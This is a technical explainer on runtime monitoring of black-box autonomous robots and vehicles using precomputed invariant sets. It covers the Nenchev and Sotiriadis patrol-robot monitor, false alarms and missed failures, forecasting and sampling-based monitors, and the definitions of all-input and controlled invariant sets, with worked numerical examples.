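# Runtime verification of opaque autonomous systems using invariant sets

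## What a runtime monitor does when it cannot see inside the system

Runtime verification checks a system while it runs. A monitor program reads measurements from the system, compares them with a precise description of acceptable behaviour, and returns a verdict such as "healthy" or "alert". The method suits drones, cars and mobile robots whose control software is too complex, too secret or too dependent on machine learning to check line by line. *Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance* (Nenchev and Sotiriadis, 2026) applies it to a patrolling robot that must keep revisiting several regions so that its information about each stays fresh. Without access to the robot's navigation software, the monitor checks whether the robot's measured state lies inside a set of states computed before the mission.

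### Testing, proof and monitoring

Testing puts a system through chosen scenarios and examines the results. It takes little effort, but nobody can choose every situation a delivery drone will meet, so it offers no formal guarantee. Schirmer (2025), in *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, therefore places it at one end of a spectrum, with formal verification at the other. In formal verification, engineers write a mathematical model of the system and prove that every possible run of the model has the desired property. They may use model checking, in which a program searches all the states of the model, though there can be too many for any computer to search. Theorem proving can handle infinitely many states but requires more expertise.

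Both kinds of proof concern the model. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, calls the difference between a design-time model and the world where the machine operates the "reality gap". A valid proof does not protect against a floor that is more slippery than the one in the model.

*Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring* (2021) contrasts classical verification, which checks whether some run of the system violates the specification, with monitoring, which checks whether one given run satisfies it. Monitoring is far easier, but its verdict covers only that run, and only as far as it has gone. A robot may operate indefinitely while a monitor has only a finite stretch of its history, so verdicts can remain inconclusive, a limit that Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, treats as central to the subject. If the requirement is that something bad never happens,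 one bad event proves a violation, but no amount of good behaviour so far can prove that the requirement will always hold.

Model checking and runtime monitoring can also work together. Luckcuck describes a project in which engineers used a model checker at design time to show that an autonomous vehicle always keeps a safe distance from others. A monitor then checked whether the surroundings still matched the model, and put the vehicle into a safe stop if they did not. Monitoring with a precomputed set is similar in that engineers analyze all possible futures on a model beforehand, and the monitor applies the result to the run in progress.

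### The black box and the machine it drives

The software that steers an autonomous robot may contain a route planner, modules trained on camera images, and code from a supplier who does not share the source. Learned components are the hardest to verify because they come with few formal guarantees and are hard to inspect. Nenchev and Sotiriadis treat all of this software as a black box, meaning that an observer can measure its outputs and their effects but cannot see its code, weights or reasoning.

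The robot's body is another matter. Its motion obeys physics, and the paper models it in one line:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k T_s$$

Here $x_k$ is the robot's position at time step $k$, $u_k$ is the velocity that the software commands, and $T_s$ is the time between steps. The new position is the old one plus velocity times time. The monitor cannot predict which velocity the software will command next, but it can calculate where each velocity would take the robot, and the motors' top speed limits the possible velocities.

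Bollig reserves "black box" for a system with no reliable model, and uses "grey box" for a model that deliberately leaves some things unspecified. By that standard, the controller alone is a black box, but the controller and robot together are a grey box, because the model describes the robot's motion without specifying which command the controller will choose.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) describe the practical benefits of this split in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial on a related technique. Checking safety takes no more work when the controller is more complex, and engineers need not repeat the check after each controller update. The systems in the tutorial also replace dangerous commands with safe ones, but a monitor that only raises alerts does not need the authority to do that. In the ideal case, which Schirmer describes, it needs no new wiring either,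 because the necessary signals already travel over a shared data bus where the monitor can read them passively. Hobbs and colleagues caution that such a safeguard increases confidence in a system, but its builders still need some confidence in the controller itself. The same caution applies to monitors.

### States, inputs and invariant sets

The state of a system is the list of quantities that determines what happens next, given whatever acts on the system from now on. For a car driving straight at a wall, the state is its distance $d$ from the wall and its speed $v$ towards it. An input is something the controller can command, here accelerating or braking. An admissible input is one the hardware can deliver, which rules out braking harder than the tyres allow. A disturbance is an influence that nobody commands, such as a gust of wind or a wet patch. Engineers can seldom predict disturbances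 but can often bound them.

The permitted states are those that break no requirement now. For the car, these are all the states in which it has not hit the wall. Hobbs and colleagues, whose example this is, point out that being in a permitted state guarantees little. A car two feet from the wall and moving at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but no driver can prevent the crash. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control: actions that seem to violate nothing now can lead to states from which failure is unavoidable.

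Engineers therefore look for a smaller set. If the strongest possible braking is $a$, the car needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop, so it can stop in time exactly when

$$v^2 \le 2ad.$$

The states that satisfy this inequality form an invariant set, meaning that a system that starts inside the set stays inside it under stated conditions on inputs and disturbances. Here the condition is that the driver brakes fully whenever the state reaches the edge of the set, where $v^2 = 2ad$. Under full braking, $v^2$ falls at the rate $2av$. The distance $d$ shrinks at the rate $v$, so $2ad$ also falls at the rate $2av$. The two sides therefore stay equal until the car stops at the wall, and the state never leaves the set.

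Hobbs and colleagues call an invariant set that lies wholly within the permitted states a "safe set", and this is the largest one for the car. The stated conditions are part of the definition because some invariant sets keep the system inside them under any admissible input, while others, including this one, require the controller to choose a suitable input. Disturbances shrink the set. If the brakes manage 8 metres per second squared on a dry road but only 6 on a wet patch, and wet patches may occur anywhere, the calculation has to use 6. The highest speed within the set at 50 metres from the wall then drops from about 28 metres per second to about 24.

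### Why a threshold alarm comes late

The simplest monitor compares a measurement with a limit. If the requirement is that the car must not touch the wall, a threshold alarm on that requirement goes off at the moment of impact. Nenchev and Sotiriadis used this type of rule as their baseline. Each region on the robot's patrol has an uncertainty value that grows while the robot is elsewhere, and the rule raises an alert when any region reaches its critical value. Because the mission fails at that value, the rule cannot give advance warning. In their laboratory runs, the monitor with precomputed sets raised alerts earlier.

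No single alarm distance works at every speed, because the danger depends on distance and speed together. A car travelling at 30 metres per second, with brakes that deliver 8 metres per second squared, needs 56 metres to stop, so an alarm at 56 metres suits it. The same alarm would sound needlessly early at 5 metres per second, where the car needs less than 2 metres, and too late at 40, where it needs 100. The edge of the invariant set is a curve that gives the right alarm distance for each speed.

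A driver alerted at that edge would still have to respond immediately. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) makes the general point that detecting an anomaly does not help if the response comes too late to intervene safely. A usable alarm for the car would go off far enough inside the edge to allow for the driver's reaction time.

A computer can also get an early warning by simulating the near future during operation, instead of relying on a precomputed set. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter, which Hobbs and colleagues discuss at length, projects a recovery manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state and takes over when the projected path meets the terrain. The unverified controller in this case is the human pilot. In May 2016 the system rescued a student pilot who had lost consciousness in a turn, pulling the aircraft out of its dive less than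 3,000 feet above the ground. Simulation copes well with complicated systems and changing surroundings, but it needs computing power on board, and its forecasts become more sensitive to noise the further ahead they reach. With a precomputed set, the monitor only has to check during the mission whether the state is in the set. However, computing the set beforehand can become intractable as the number of state variables grows, so Nenchev and Sotiriadis replace one large set with several small ones.

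### False alarms, missed failures and two slippery words

A monitor can raise a false alarm when no failure is coming, or miss a failure by reporting that the system is healthy when one is coming. Which error is worse depends on the machine. During the development of the F-16 system, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off. Its designers therefore aimed for very late interventions, and didn't count a manoeuvre as a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. Lift doors need the opposite balance, because failing to detect a person in the doorway is intolerable, while a needless stop is a minor inconvenience since people can usually take the stairs.

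Soundness and completeness each rule out one of these two kinds of error. Let $S$ be a reference set, meaning the states that ought to count as healthy, and let $M$ be the set of states that the monitor reports as healthy. The monitor is sound if it raises no false alarms, meaning that it alerts only when the state is outside $S$ ($S \subseteq M$). It is complete if it alerts on every state outside $S$ ($M \subseteq S$). A monitor with both properties has $M = S$. Neither property is enough on its own, because a monitor that never alerts is sound and one that always alerts is complete.

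Nenchev and Sotiriadis use the words in this way, as do others in runtime verification. In *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019), Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues call a monitor sound if it rejects only runs that violate the property and accepts only runs that satisfy it. They call it "violation-complete" if it rejects every run that violates the property. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026) also takes soundness to mean that a monitor gives a verdict only when what the verdict reports is true.

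Many authors mean the reverse. Meyer, in *Soundness and Completeness*, calls an analysis sound if it reports all errors and complete if it reports only errors. Smaragdakis (2016), in *From Soundiness to Soundness*, linked the conflict to a division within program analysis: a sound dynamic analysis, which examines a program as it runs, typically warns only of true bugs, while a sound static analysis, which examines the code without running it, catches all of them. Not all monitor builders follow this division, so readers have to check what each paper means by "sound monitor". Krsmanović, Kohn and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Zonotope Reduction*, who monitor a simulated robot arm, tie soundness to the guarantee that their monitor never misses an actual violation, and they accept some false positives in return.

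Meyer also shows that "sound" and "complete" have no meaning until someone decides what counts as a violation. Suppose a bank's check declines a legitimate card payment. In Meyer's usage, this mistake makes the check incomplete if its purpose is to stop fraud, and unsound if its purpose is to let customers pay.

For a monitor built on sets, a reference set determines which alerts are false and which violations are missed, and that set comes from a model. Nenchev and Sotiriadis state that their monitor, which needs less computation, gives no false alarms and no misses with respect to the set for the full system. This claim compares two calculations, which reflect the real world only as well as the model behind them does. Suppose the reference set for the car assumes braking of 8 metres per second squared, but the road is icy and allows only 3. A car 50 metres from the wall at 25 metres per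 second needs 39 metres to stop according to the model and 104 metres on the ice. A monitor that reproduces the reference set perfectly returns "healthy" and the car hits the wall, although the monitor is still sound and complete relative to that set. When Nenchev and Sotiriadis tested their robot, they instead counted an alert as false if no actual violation followed within a grace period, and a good result on one measure does not guarantee a good result on the other.

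### From model to alert

The work starts with a model. Engineers write down the equations of motion, the admissible inputs, the bounds on disturbances and the permitted states. For the patrolling robot the list includes its top speed and the highest acceptable uncertainty for each region. A computer then calculates the invariant set from this model offline, which here means before deployment. (Schirmer and others also speak of "offline monitoring", by which they mean the analysis of logs after a run has ended.)

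Once the robot is moving, the monitor reads the measured state at every time step and tests whether it lies in the stored set. In the patrol example, it checks the measurements against lists of linear inequalities. If the monitor also receives the current command, it can use the motion model to calculate the next position and flag an exit one step before it happens. The monitor reports "healthy" if the state is inside the set and raises an alert otherwise. Nenchev and Sotiriadis's monitor also reports which regions are at risk when it raises an alert.

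The response to an alert is a separate design decision. Luckcuck's options range from logging the alert, to calling a responsible human, to blocking the system's action. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that designers decide in advance how to respond to each monitored condition, how soon, and who is responsible. They should also specify what happens when the monitor itself fails, for instance because its data are stale or its limits are wrong.

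## The assumptions that replace knowledge of the internals

A monitor that cannot inspect a robot's software needs other information to predict where the robot could go next. Nenchev and Sotiriadis use a model of how the robot moves, a bound on its commands, bounds on disturbances, and a list of the signals that reach the monitor.

The most important of these assumptions is the bound on the commands. If the robot can travel at most 0.6 metres per second along each axis, then one second from now it will be somewhere in a square that extends 0.6 metres from its present position in each direction, whatever the software does. Nenchev and Sotiriadis set the bound for their laboratory robot by adding 0.1 metres per second to the platform's top speed of 0.26, because the robot does not track its planned path exactly. A wider bound covers more unexpected behaviour, but it also includes movements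 that the robot never makes.

### The surveillance model

The model starts from the motion rule given earlier, $x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k T_s$, and adds an uncertainty $z_i$ for each region $i$, a number that stands for how out of date the robot's information about the region is. The positions from which the robot can observe the region form its observation set, $\mathrm{Obs}_i$. At every step the model multiplies the uncertainty by a factor that depends on whether the robot is in this set:

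$$z_{i,k+1} = \gamma_i(x_k)\, z_{i,k}, \qquad \gamma_i(x_k) \in \begin{cases} [a_i^{\min},\, a_i^{\max}] & \text{if } x_k \in \mathrm{Obs}_i \\ [b_i^{\min},\, b_i^{\max}] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A region's uncertainty falls while the robot observes the region, because the $a$ values lie between 0 and 1, and grows while the robot is elsewhere, because the $b$ values are greater than 1. Each region therefore has two modes, observed and unobserved, and the robot's position alone determines which applies. Control engineers call a system that switches between rules this way a hybrid system. The mission fails when any region's uncertainty exceeds its limit, $z_i^{\mathrm{crit}}$.

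The factors are ranges because conditions vary. In the laboratory, for example, uncertainty fell more slowly in a region where the robot had detected many new objects. The ranges allow infinitely many sequences of factors, but the monitor only needs to check the largest factors, $a_i^{\max}$ and $b_i^{\max}$. Because uncertainty is never negative, the update is monotone, meaning that a larger factor or a larger current value never gives a smaller value at the next step. Along any path the robot might follow, the largest factors therefore give an uncertainty at least as high as any other factors in the ranges would. If that uncertainty stays under the limit, the uncertainty for all the other factors does too.

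The argument works because only high uncertainty counts as failure. A water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry would need a check at both ends of the range.

### The two-region example in numbers

Nenchev and Sotiriadis illustrate the model with a robot that patrols two regions in a rectangular workspace. The lengths below can be read as metres.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Workspace | $[0, 5] \times [0, 3.5]$ |
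| Centres of the regions | $(1, 1.5)$ and $(4, 1.5)$ |
| Observation sets | squares around the centres, half-side 0.7 |
| Time step | 1 second |
| Speed | at most 0.6 along each axis |
| Factor while observed | 0.65 to 0.80, worst case 0.80 |
| Factor while unobserved | 1.05 to 1.15, worst case 1.15 |
| Uncertainty limit | 4 for each region |

Because the speed limit applies to each axis separately, the robot can move diagonally at up to 0.85. The observation squares extend from 0.3 to 1.7 and from 3.3 to 4.7 along the length of the workspace, which leaves a gap of 1.6 between them. A robot that starts at the edge of one square reaches the other in three steps. It is in the gap for two of the time steps in between, and observes neither region then.

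With the worst-case factors, an unobserved region's uncertainty rises from 1 to above 4 in ten seconds, and it takes seven seconds of observation to bring it from 4 back below 1. The shortest regular patrol that keeps uncertainty from growing from one round to the next lasts 18 seconds, with seven seconds at each region and two seconds crossing the gap each way. Each region therefore goes unobserved for 11 seconds per round. If its uncertainty is 0.84 when the robot leaves, it reaches 3.9 before observation resumes. A one-second stall would raise that to 4.5 and make the patrol fail.

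The area outside an observation square is a rectangle with a hole in it. Standard software for computing invariant sets works with convex shapes, which have no holes or dents, so this area must be cut into pieces, each with its own mode. To keep the example small, Nenchev and Sotiriadis kept only the piece between the two squares. Their model of the whole system has three modes, in which the robot observes the first region, the second, or neither.

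### How the five assumptions can fail

Nenchev and Sotiriadis state five assumptions. One is that engineers know each region's observation set, or have "conservatively over-approximated" it. If the set is too large, however, the model lets uncertainty fall while the robot is in places where it cannot see the region, and a monitor built on that model can miss failures. The same error can happen in a warehouse when a pallet hides a shelf from positions that the map lists as good viewpoints. For noisy measurements, they suggest shrinking the observation sets by a margin, which is safer than enlarging them.

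They also assume that, given the robot's position, the uncertainty of each region evolves independently of the others. They note that this can fail for a robot watching for forest fires, because wind-blown smoke can raise the uncertainty of several regions at once.

The third assumption is that uncertainty changes by bounded amounts, always falling under observation and always growing without it. This may fail when a crowd rearranges a market square faster than a robot can map it, because uncertainty then grows even while the robot is watching. Because the model changes uncertainty by multiplication, each second of observation in the example offsets about 1.6 seconds of absence, however long the robot has already been watching. If the robot spent an hour at one region, the model would let it stay away for more than an hour and a half before uncertainty returned to its starting level, though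 a fire can start a minute after the robot leaves. A minimum value for $z_i$ would prevent this, but the model has none.

The fourth assumption is that the stated bounds cover all disturbances, including minor faults and attacks that stay within the specification. The motion equation has no disturbance term, so any wheel slip or push has to fit within the bound on speed. A person who picks the robot up and puts it down in another room breaks that bound in one step. An attacker also has no reason to stay within the specification.

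Finally, the monitor must receive the robot's position and either a measurement of each region's uncertainty or a substitute computed from other data. Access to the robot's commands is optional. Position estimates can drift, and no sensor measures uncertainty directly. In the laboratory, uncertainty was computed from the robot's position and from new objects detected by its laser scanner. A substitute based on position alone would record a region as observed even if the camera were covered. Incomplete logs and falsified signals cause further problems that need separate remedies.

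### Forecasts from recent measurements

Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems*, do without a motion model and a bound on the commands. Their monitor extrapolates from the last few measured states. Suppose it has three positions, $x_{-2}$, $x_{-1}$ and $x_0$, measured at intervals of $\tau$ seconds. It estimates the current speed as $v = (x_0 - x_{-1})/\tau$ and the acceleration as $a = (x_0 - 2x_{-1} + x_{-2})/\tau^2$. The forecast for $m$ intervals ahead is then

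$$\hat{x}_m = x_0 + v\,m\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}a\,(m\tau)^2.$$

The forecast is a Taylor polynomial of degree 2, and a polynomial of degree $l$ uses $l+1$ measurements. The monitor raises a warning if any forecast state breaks the safety requirement. With degree 1, the forecast is a straight line at constant speed, as in the widely used time-to-collision measure for road vehicles.

Henzinger and colleagues prove that the forecast error is of order $(m\tau)^{l+1} + \tau$. The first term comes from cutting the polynomial off at degree $l$, and it dominates as the forecast reaches further ahead. The second arises because the monitor must estimate speed and acceleration from past measurements. For instance, the difference between two positions gives the average speed over the last interval, which may differ from the current speed.

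The proof requires the system's path to be smooth, meaning that its first $l+1$ derivatives exist and are continuous. Calculating the error bound numerically also requires knowing how large those derivatives can get, which observing a black box does not reveal. In the patrol model, the software may switch from full speed forwards to full speed backwards between one step and the next. A straight-line forecast made just before such a switch would be wrong by 3.6 metres after three seconds. The algorithm still produces forecasts in such cases, but the error bound no longer applies. An invariant set computed from the bound on commands takes the reversal into account.

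The simulated tests used a model racing car, which had to stay at least half a metre from the edge of the track, and a simplified F-16, which had to stay between 1,000 and 45,000 feet. The racing car had 70 different controllers, 54 of which followed a planned path. With these 54 and a half-second forecast, the new monitor missed 269 unsafe cases over about 2.6 million steps, while time-to-collision missed 11,232. It also raised a third as many false alarms. The other 16 controllers steered towards the largest free space, which made the car's movements less smooth. The monitor again missed far fewer unsafe cases, 711 against 19,011, but its false alarms rose to 36,329, almost three times as many as time-to-collision produced. In the F-16 tests neither method missed a violation, and the new monitor reduced false alarms from 298,477 to 20,309. Each forecast took at most about two milliseconds.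 These are strong results for a method that needs so little computation, although the results with the jerkier controllers show that performance depends on the same smoothness as the proof.

Several monitors from 2025 rely on statistical calibration instead of smoothness. They use conformal prediction, which measures the errors of earlier forecasts and sets a margin wide enough to have covered a chosen share of them. This guarantees that future errors will fall within the margin at about the chosen rate, provided that new situations resemble the earlier ones. That condition is hard to meet when a robot enters unfamiliar surroundings. The monitor in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) therefore updates its alarm threshold during operation from recent errors. It can use only forecasts whose outcomes are known, so the update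 lags behind a sudden change by the length of the forecast.

A single forecast also works badly when the software may do one of several different things. If a robot at a junction may turn left or right, the average of the two paths may run into a wall. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (2025) generates many possible futures with a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, and calibrates a separate margin for each type of behaviour. Simpler tools can be enough for other tasks. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) makes a linear forecast from the last three measurements and compares it with similar moments in earlier safe flights. The resulting warning signal rose as a simulated aircraft approached failure. Removing the forecasting step made the monitor worse, even when it was given the exact safety limit.

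### Invariant sets estimated from samples

Engineers can also estimate an invariant set from observed behaviour, though the result usually has a weaker property than true invariance. *Data-driven computation of invariant sets of discrete time-invariant black-box systems* (2019) presents its probabilistic guarantees for such sets as the first rigorous ones for nonlinear black boxes. Its sets are "almost invariant", meaning the system may leave them from a small fraction of their states.

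Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Guaranteed Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems with Scenario Sampling*, apply the idea to driving software. A simulator controls the surrounding traffic, and the authors treat the actions of the car under test as a bounded disturbance. To check a proposed set in the simplest case, where neither the car nor the traffic behaves randomly, they start the simulation from randomly chosen states in the set and see whether the car leaves. Suppose it would leave from more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the states. The chance that $N$ random starts all miss those states is then less than $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. To push this chance down to $\beta$, the tester needs

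$$N \ge \frac{\ln \beta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

runs without an exit. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 99 per cent confidence, that comes to 4,603 runs.

The paper's algorithm searches for the largest such set by removing states that lead to failure and exploring new ones. The tests used two simulated drivers, each following another car, and three state variables: the speeds of the two cars and the gap between them. The search took 1,070 seconds of simulated time for the aggressive driver and 1,720 for the cautious one. As expected, the cautious driver's set contained all of the aggressive driver's. But the work required grows exponentially with the number of variables, and the method relies on restarting from any chosen state, which is possible in a simulator but rarely on a road. A follow-up, *A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling* (2021),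 extends the approach to a mobile robot that avoids collisions. It shows that, under certain conditions, testers can concentrate on dangerous cases without distorting the final result.

Even a small fraction of bad states can mean a high risk over time. If each step carried an independent 0.1 per cent chance of leaving the set, a robot taking ten steps per second would almost certainly leave within ten minutes. Successive states are not independent random draws, so the true risk could be much lower, or higher if the software tends to steer towards the bad states. The samples also describe only one version of the software, so engineers have to repeat the sampling after each controller update. They do not have to do this for a set computed from the motion model alone.

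Wu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Convex Computations for Controlled Safety Invariant Sets of Black-box Discrete-time Dynamical Systems*, treat the machine's dynamics as the black box and look for a set in which some command can keep it. They describe the edge of the set by a formula with adjustable coefficients and fit these to sampled transitions by linear programming, a fast and standard kind of optimization. Their guarantee, too, covers one step and a fraction of the states, with a stated confidence. In the version without commands, the number of samples needed is

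$$N \ge \frac{2}{\alpha}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + m + 1\right),$$

where $m$ is the number of coefficients, $\beta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong, and $\alpha$ is the volume of bad states as a share of the whole permitted space. The number of state variables does not appear, which the authors count as an advantage over earlier work. It can return through $m$, though. A general polynomial of degree 4 has 15 coefficients in two variables and 210 in six. The guarantee is also weaker for small sets: with $\alpha = 0.01$, a set that fills a tenth of the space may contain up to 10 per cent bad states.

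Engineers can be certain that a set is invariant if they know more about the system. The algorithm in *Synthesizing provably invariant sets via stochastically sampled data* (Strong, Kashani and colleagues, 2025) requires an upper bound $L$ on how fast nearby states can move apart, so that two states at distance $r$ are at most $Lr$ apart one step later. It divides the permitted space into cubes and finds the recorded state nearest to the centre of each one. It then uses $L$ and where that state went next to calculate an area that must contain the next state from anywhere in the cube. It keeps the cube if this area lies wholly within the candidate set and discards it if the area lies wholly outside. Otherwise it splits the cube, down to a minimum size, and leaves out whatever is still unclear. It repeats this until nothing changes, and the remaining set is invariant without exceptions. The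 recordings can come from any past operation, but they must be free of noise, and the result may be empty if they are sparse or $L$ is large. Each split of a cube in $n$ variables also creates $2^n$ new ones, which would be 4,096 for a robot with two position variables and ten regions.

*Robust Data-Driven Invariant Sets for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) allows for noise with a known bound. In its test case, the coefficients of the equations were unknown, and 30 recorded pairs of states and inputs were enough to compute a set that is invariant for every system consistent with the data. This set was smaller than the true maximal invariant set, so a monitor using it would sometimes raise an alert while the system was still inside the maximal set.

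### Learned monitors of operating conditions

Some systems have no convenient state variables from which to build a set. A camera-based landing system may work well in clear weather and fail in fog, and nobody can write down an equation for the difference. Engineers call the conditions in which a system can operate safely its operational design domain. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* presents a way to train a monitor that predicts, from a sequence of observations, when the system is about to leave this domain. The learning algorithm proposes a monitor, tests it against the system's behaviour and improves it using the cases it gets wrong. The paper's example is autonomous driving. Such a monitor has only been checked on the cases the tests produced.

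van der Maas and Junges (2025), in *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*, show what it takes to get a full proof. They assume complete knowledge of a hidden Markov model, which lists the system's possible states, the probability of moving from each to the others, and what the monitor observes in each. In their toy example a car drives on dry or icy road and may slide off, but the sensor cannot distinguish ice from being off the road. After the readings dry, icy, icy, the probability that the car has left the road is 13/22, or about 59 per cent. After dry, icy it is only 10 per cent. For sequences of up to three readings and an alarm threshold of 25 per cent, a monitor that raises an alarm after two icy readings in a row is therefore correct. Their program learns such monitors and proves that they make no mistakes, in some cases across $10^{22}$ possible sequences of observations.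 An engineer with a true black box does not have such a model.

*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) learns the model from simulation runs. A finite number of runs cannot determine a probability exactly, so the method learns a range for each one, and the monitor reports the highest risk consistent with those ranges. Where data are scarce, the ranges stay wide and the risk estimates are cautious. The paper compares this monitor with an ideal one that uses the true probabilities, in scenarios such as a plane landing while vehicles cross the runway. In a typical case with two robots, a monitor using single estimated probabilities understated the risk for almost half of the observation sequences, while the monitor using ranges almost never did. Two methods that learn to predict risk directly from data, without a model, were much less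 accurate. Using ranges takes more computing time, about 20 milliseconds per estimate in one benchmark, compared with 0.003 milliseconds for the simplest alternative.

With unlimited data, the learned monitor converges to the ideal one, but only if the learner starts with the correct list of states. When the authors withheld some of the variables from the learner, this guarantee no longer held, and in a test based on the game of snakes and ladders the monitor began to underestimate risks. Large state spaces were also a problem. In a landing scenario with 10,760 states, every method's estimates were far from the ideal, which the authors attribute partly to how rarely violations occurred in the simulations.

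## Kinds of invariant set and what leaving each one shows

The car approaching a wall stays in its invariant set only if the driver brakes at the edge. A monitor cannot rely on an opaque controller to take the corresponding action. The meaning of an alert therefore depends on whether the set is defined to be invariant under every command the machine can carry out, under at least one suitable command, or under every command within the limits the controller is supposed to obey.

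### Three definitions

Suppose the next state is $x^+ = f(x, u, w)$, where $x$ is the current state, $u$ is a command from the admissible set $U$, and $w$ is a disturbance from the allowed set $W$. Let $X$ be the set of permitted states. All three definitions concern a set $S \subseteq X$.

$S$ is an all-input invariant set if

$$\forall x \in S,\ \forall u \in U,\ \forall w \in W:\quad f(x,u,w) \in S.$$

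The state stays in $S$ whatever the controller commands and whatever the surroundings do within their bounds. The command counts as one more disturbance.

$S$ is a controlled invariant set if

$$\forall x \in S,\ \exists u \in U,\ \forall w \in W:\quad f(x,u,w) \in S.$$

From each state in a controlled invariant set, at least one command keeps the next state in the set under every allowed disturbance. The controller must choose this command before it can measure the disturbance. *Automaton-based Implicit Controlled Invariant Set Computation for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2021) has a separate definition for disturbances that the controller can measure first. For example, in the system $x^+ = x + u + w$, suppose $u$ and $w$ both lie between −1 and 1 and $x$ must stay between −0.5 and 0.5. A controller that can measure $w$ first can cancel it, so the permitted states together form a controlled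 invariant set. A controller that cannot measure $w$ first has no such set, because the disturbance alone spreads the next state over a range of width 2 and the permitted range has width 1.

For the remaining definition, let $C(x)$ be the commands that a behaviour contract allows in state $x$. $S$ is invariant under the contract if

$$\forall x \in S,\ \forall u \in C(x),\ \forall w \in W:\quad f(x,u,w) \in S.$$

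Here the range of commands may vary with the current state. *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control* (Bertsekas, 1972) already includes this idea. A promise that depends on the past, such as a maximum time between visits to a region, does not fit this form directly. Engineers first have to extend the state with a count of the steps since the last visit.

The three kinds are nested. An all-input invariant set is also invariant under any contract, since a contract only removes commands. If the contract allows at least one command in every state, any set invariant under it is also a controlled invariant set.

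### Why each kind has a largest set

The union of any collection of all-input invariant sets, finite or infinite, is also all-input invariant, because a state in the union lies in at least one of the sets and its next state stays in that set. The same reasoning works for sets under a contract and for controlled invariant sets, where the controller picks a command that suits whichever set the state is in. The union of all the invariant sets of one kind within $X$ is therefore the largest invariant set of that kind in $X$. *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems* (Rungger and Tabuada, 2016) relies on this argument for controlled sets. *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions* (Wang and Axehill, 2026) proves the counterpart for sets that must remain invariant under every disturbance.

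The maximal set may still be empty. The empty set meets all three definitions because it contains no state that could violate them, and for some systems it is the only set that meets them.

A monitor can use any invariant set to support the verdict "healthy", but it needs the maximal set for its alerts to be very informative. A state that has left a smaller set may still lie in the maximal one, in which case no guarantee has been lost.

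### Two systems with one state variable

In the system $x^+ = 2x + u$, the state must satisfy $|x| \le 5$ and the input must satisfy $|u| \le 1$. The state doubles at every step, and the controller can correct it by at most 1. *Computing control invariant sets of nonlinear systems* (Decardi-Nelson and Liu, 2022) uses two independent copies of this system as an example.

If $|x| \le 1$, the command $u = -x$ gives $x^+ = x$, so the controller can hold the state where it is. If $x$ is above 1, even the strongest correction, $u = -1$, gives

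$$x^+ - 1 = 2(x - 1),$$

so the distance beyond 1 doubles at every step. From 1.1, the state reaches 7.4 after six steps under the best possible control. Negative states behave in the same way, so the maximal controlled invariant set is $[-1, 1]$, a fifth of the permitted range.

The maximal all-input invariant set is empty. From $x = 0$, applying $u = 1$ three times takes the state to 1, then 3, then 7. Repeating $u = 1$ drives any state above −1 upwards without limit, and repeating $u = -1$ drives any state below 1 downwards without limit. Every state falls into at least one of these cases.

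A contract can give a set in between. Suppose the supplier promises that the controller always pushes the state towards zero with a strength between $|x|$ and $2|x|$, both limits capped at 0.5. While $|x| \le 0.5$, the next state never overshoots zero and is never further from zero than the current one. When $|x| > 0.5$, the promised push is too weak and $|x|$ grows. The maximal set under this contract is therefore $[-0.5, 0.5]$.

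Replacing the 2 with 0.5 gives $x^+ = 0.5x + u$ with the same bounds. The magnitude of the next state is then at most $2.5 + 1 = 3.5$. Every command therefore keeps every permitted state within the limits, so all of $[-5, 5]$ is an all-input invariant set and the three maximal sets coincide.

Even in this well-behaved system, a slightly tighter limit can make the all-input set empty. A constant command of $u = 1$ moves the state ever closer to 2. If the limit on $|x|$ is tightened from 5 to 2, the whole permitted range is all-input invariant. If it is tightened to 1.9, the all-input set is empty, although the controlled set is still the whole range because $u = 0$ halves the state. Wang and Axehill prove a general version of this for linear systems whose state would decay exponentially without disturbances. If the permitted set is closed, meaning that it includes its boundary, the maximal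 set is nonempty exactly when the permitted set contains every state that disturbances can keep driving the system to in the long run.

Raising the limit on commands can enlarge a controlled set but shrink an all-input set. In the doubling system, raising the limit on $|u|$ from 1 to 2 widens the controlled set to $[-2, 2]$, because the controller can correct more strongly. In the halving system, raising it from 1 to 3 empties the all-input set, because a constant command of 3 now drives the state towards 6. The margin that Nenchev and Sotiriadis added to their robot's top speed therefore makes an all-input calculation more cautious, but a controlled calculation with the same margin would assume speed the robot does not have.

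### What a monitor learns from an exit

From any state outside the maximal all-input set, some sequence of admissible commands and allowed disturbances leads to a forbidden state after finitely many steps. Otherwise every path from that state would stay in permitted states forever, and the state would belong to the maximal set. An alert therefore means that failure is possible, though a competent controller may well avoid it. In the doubling system, an all-input monitor would raise an alert at every step, however good the controller was. Someone who counts an alert as false when no failure follows would count many such alerts as false, even though failure was possible each time.

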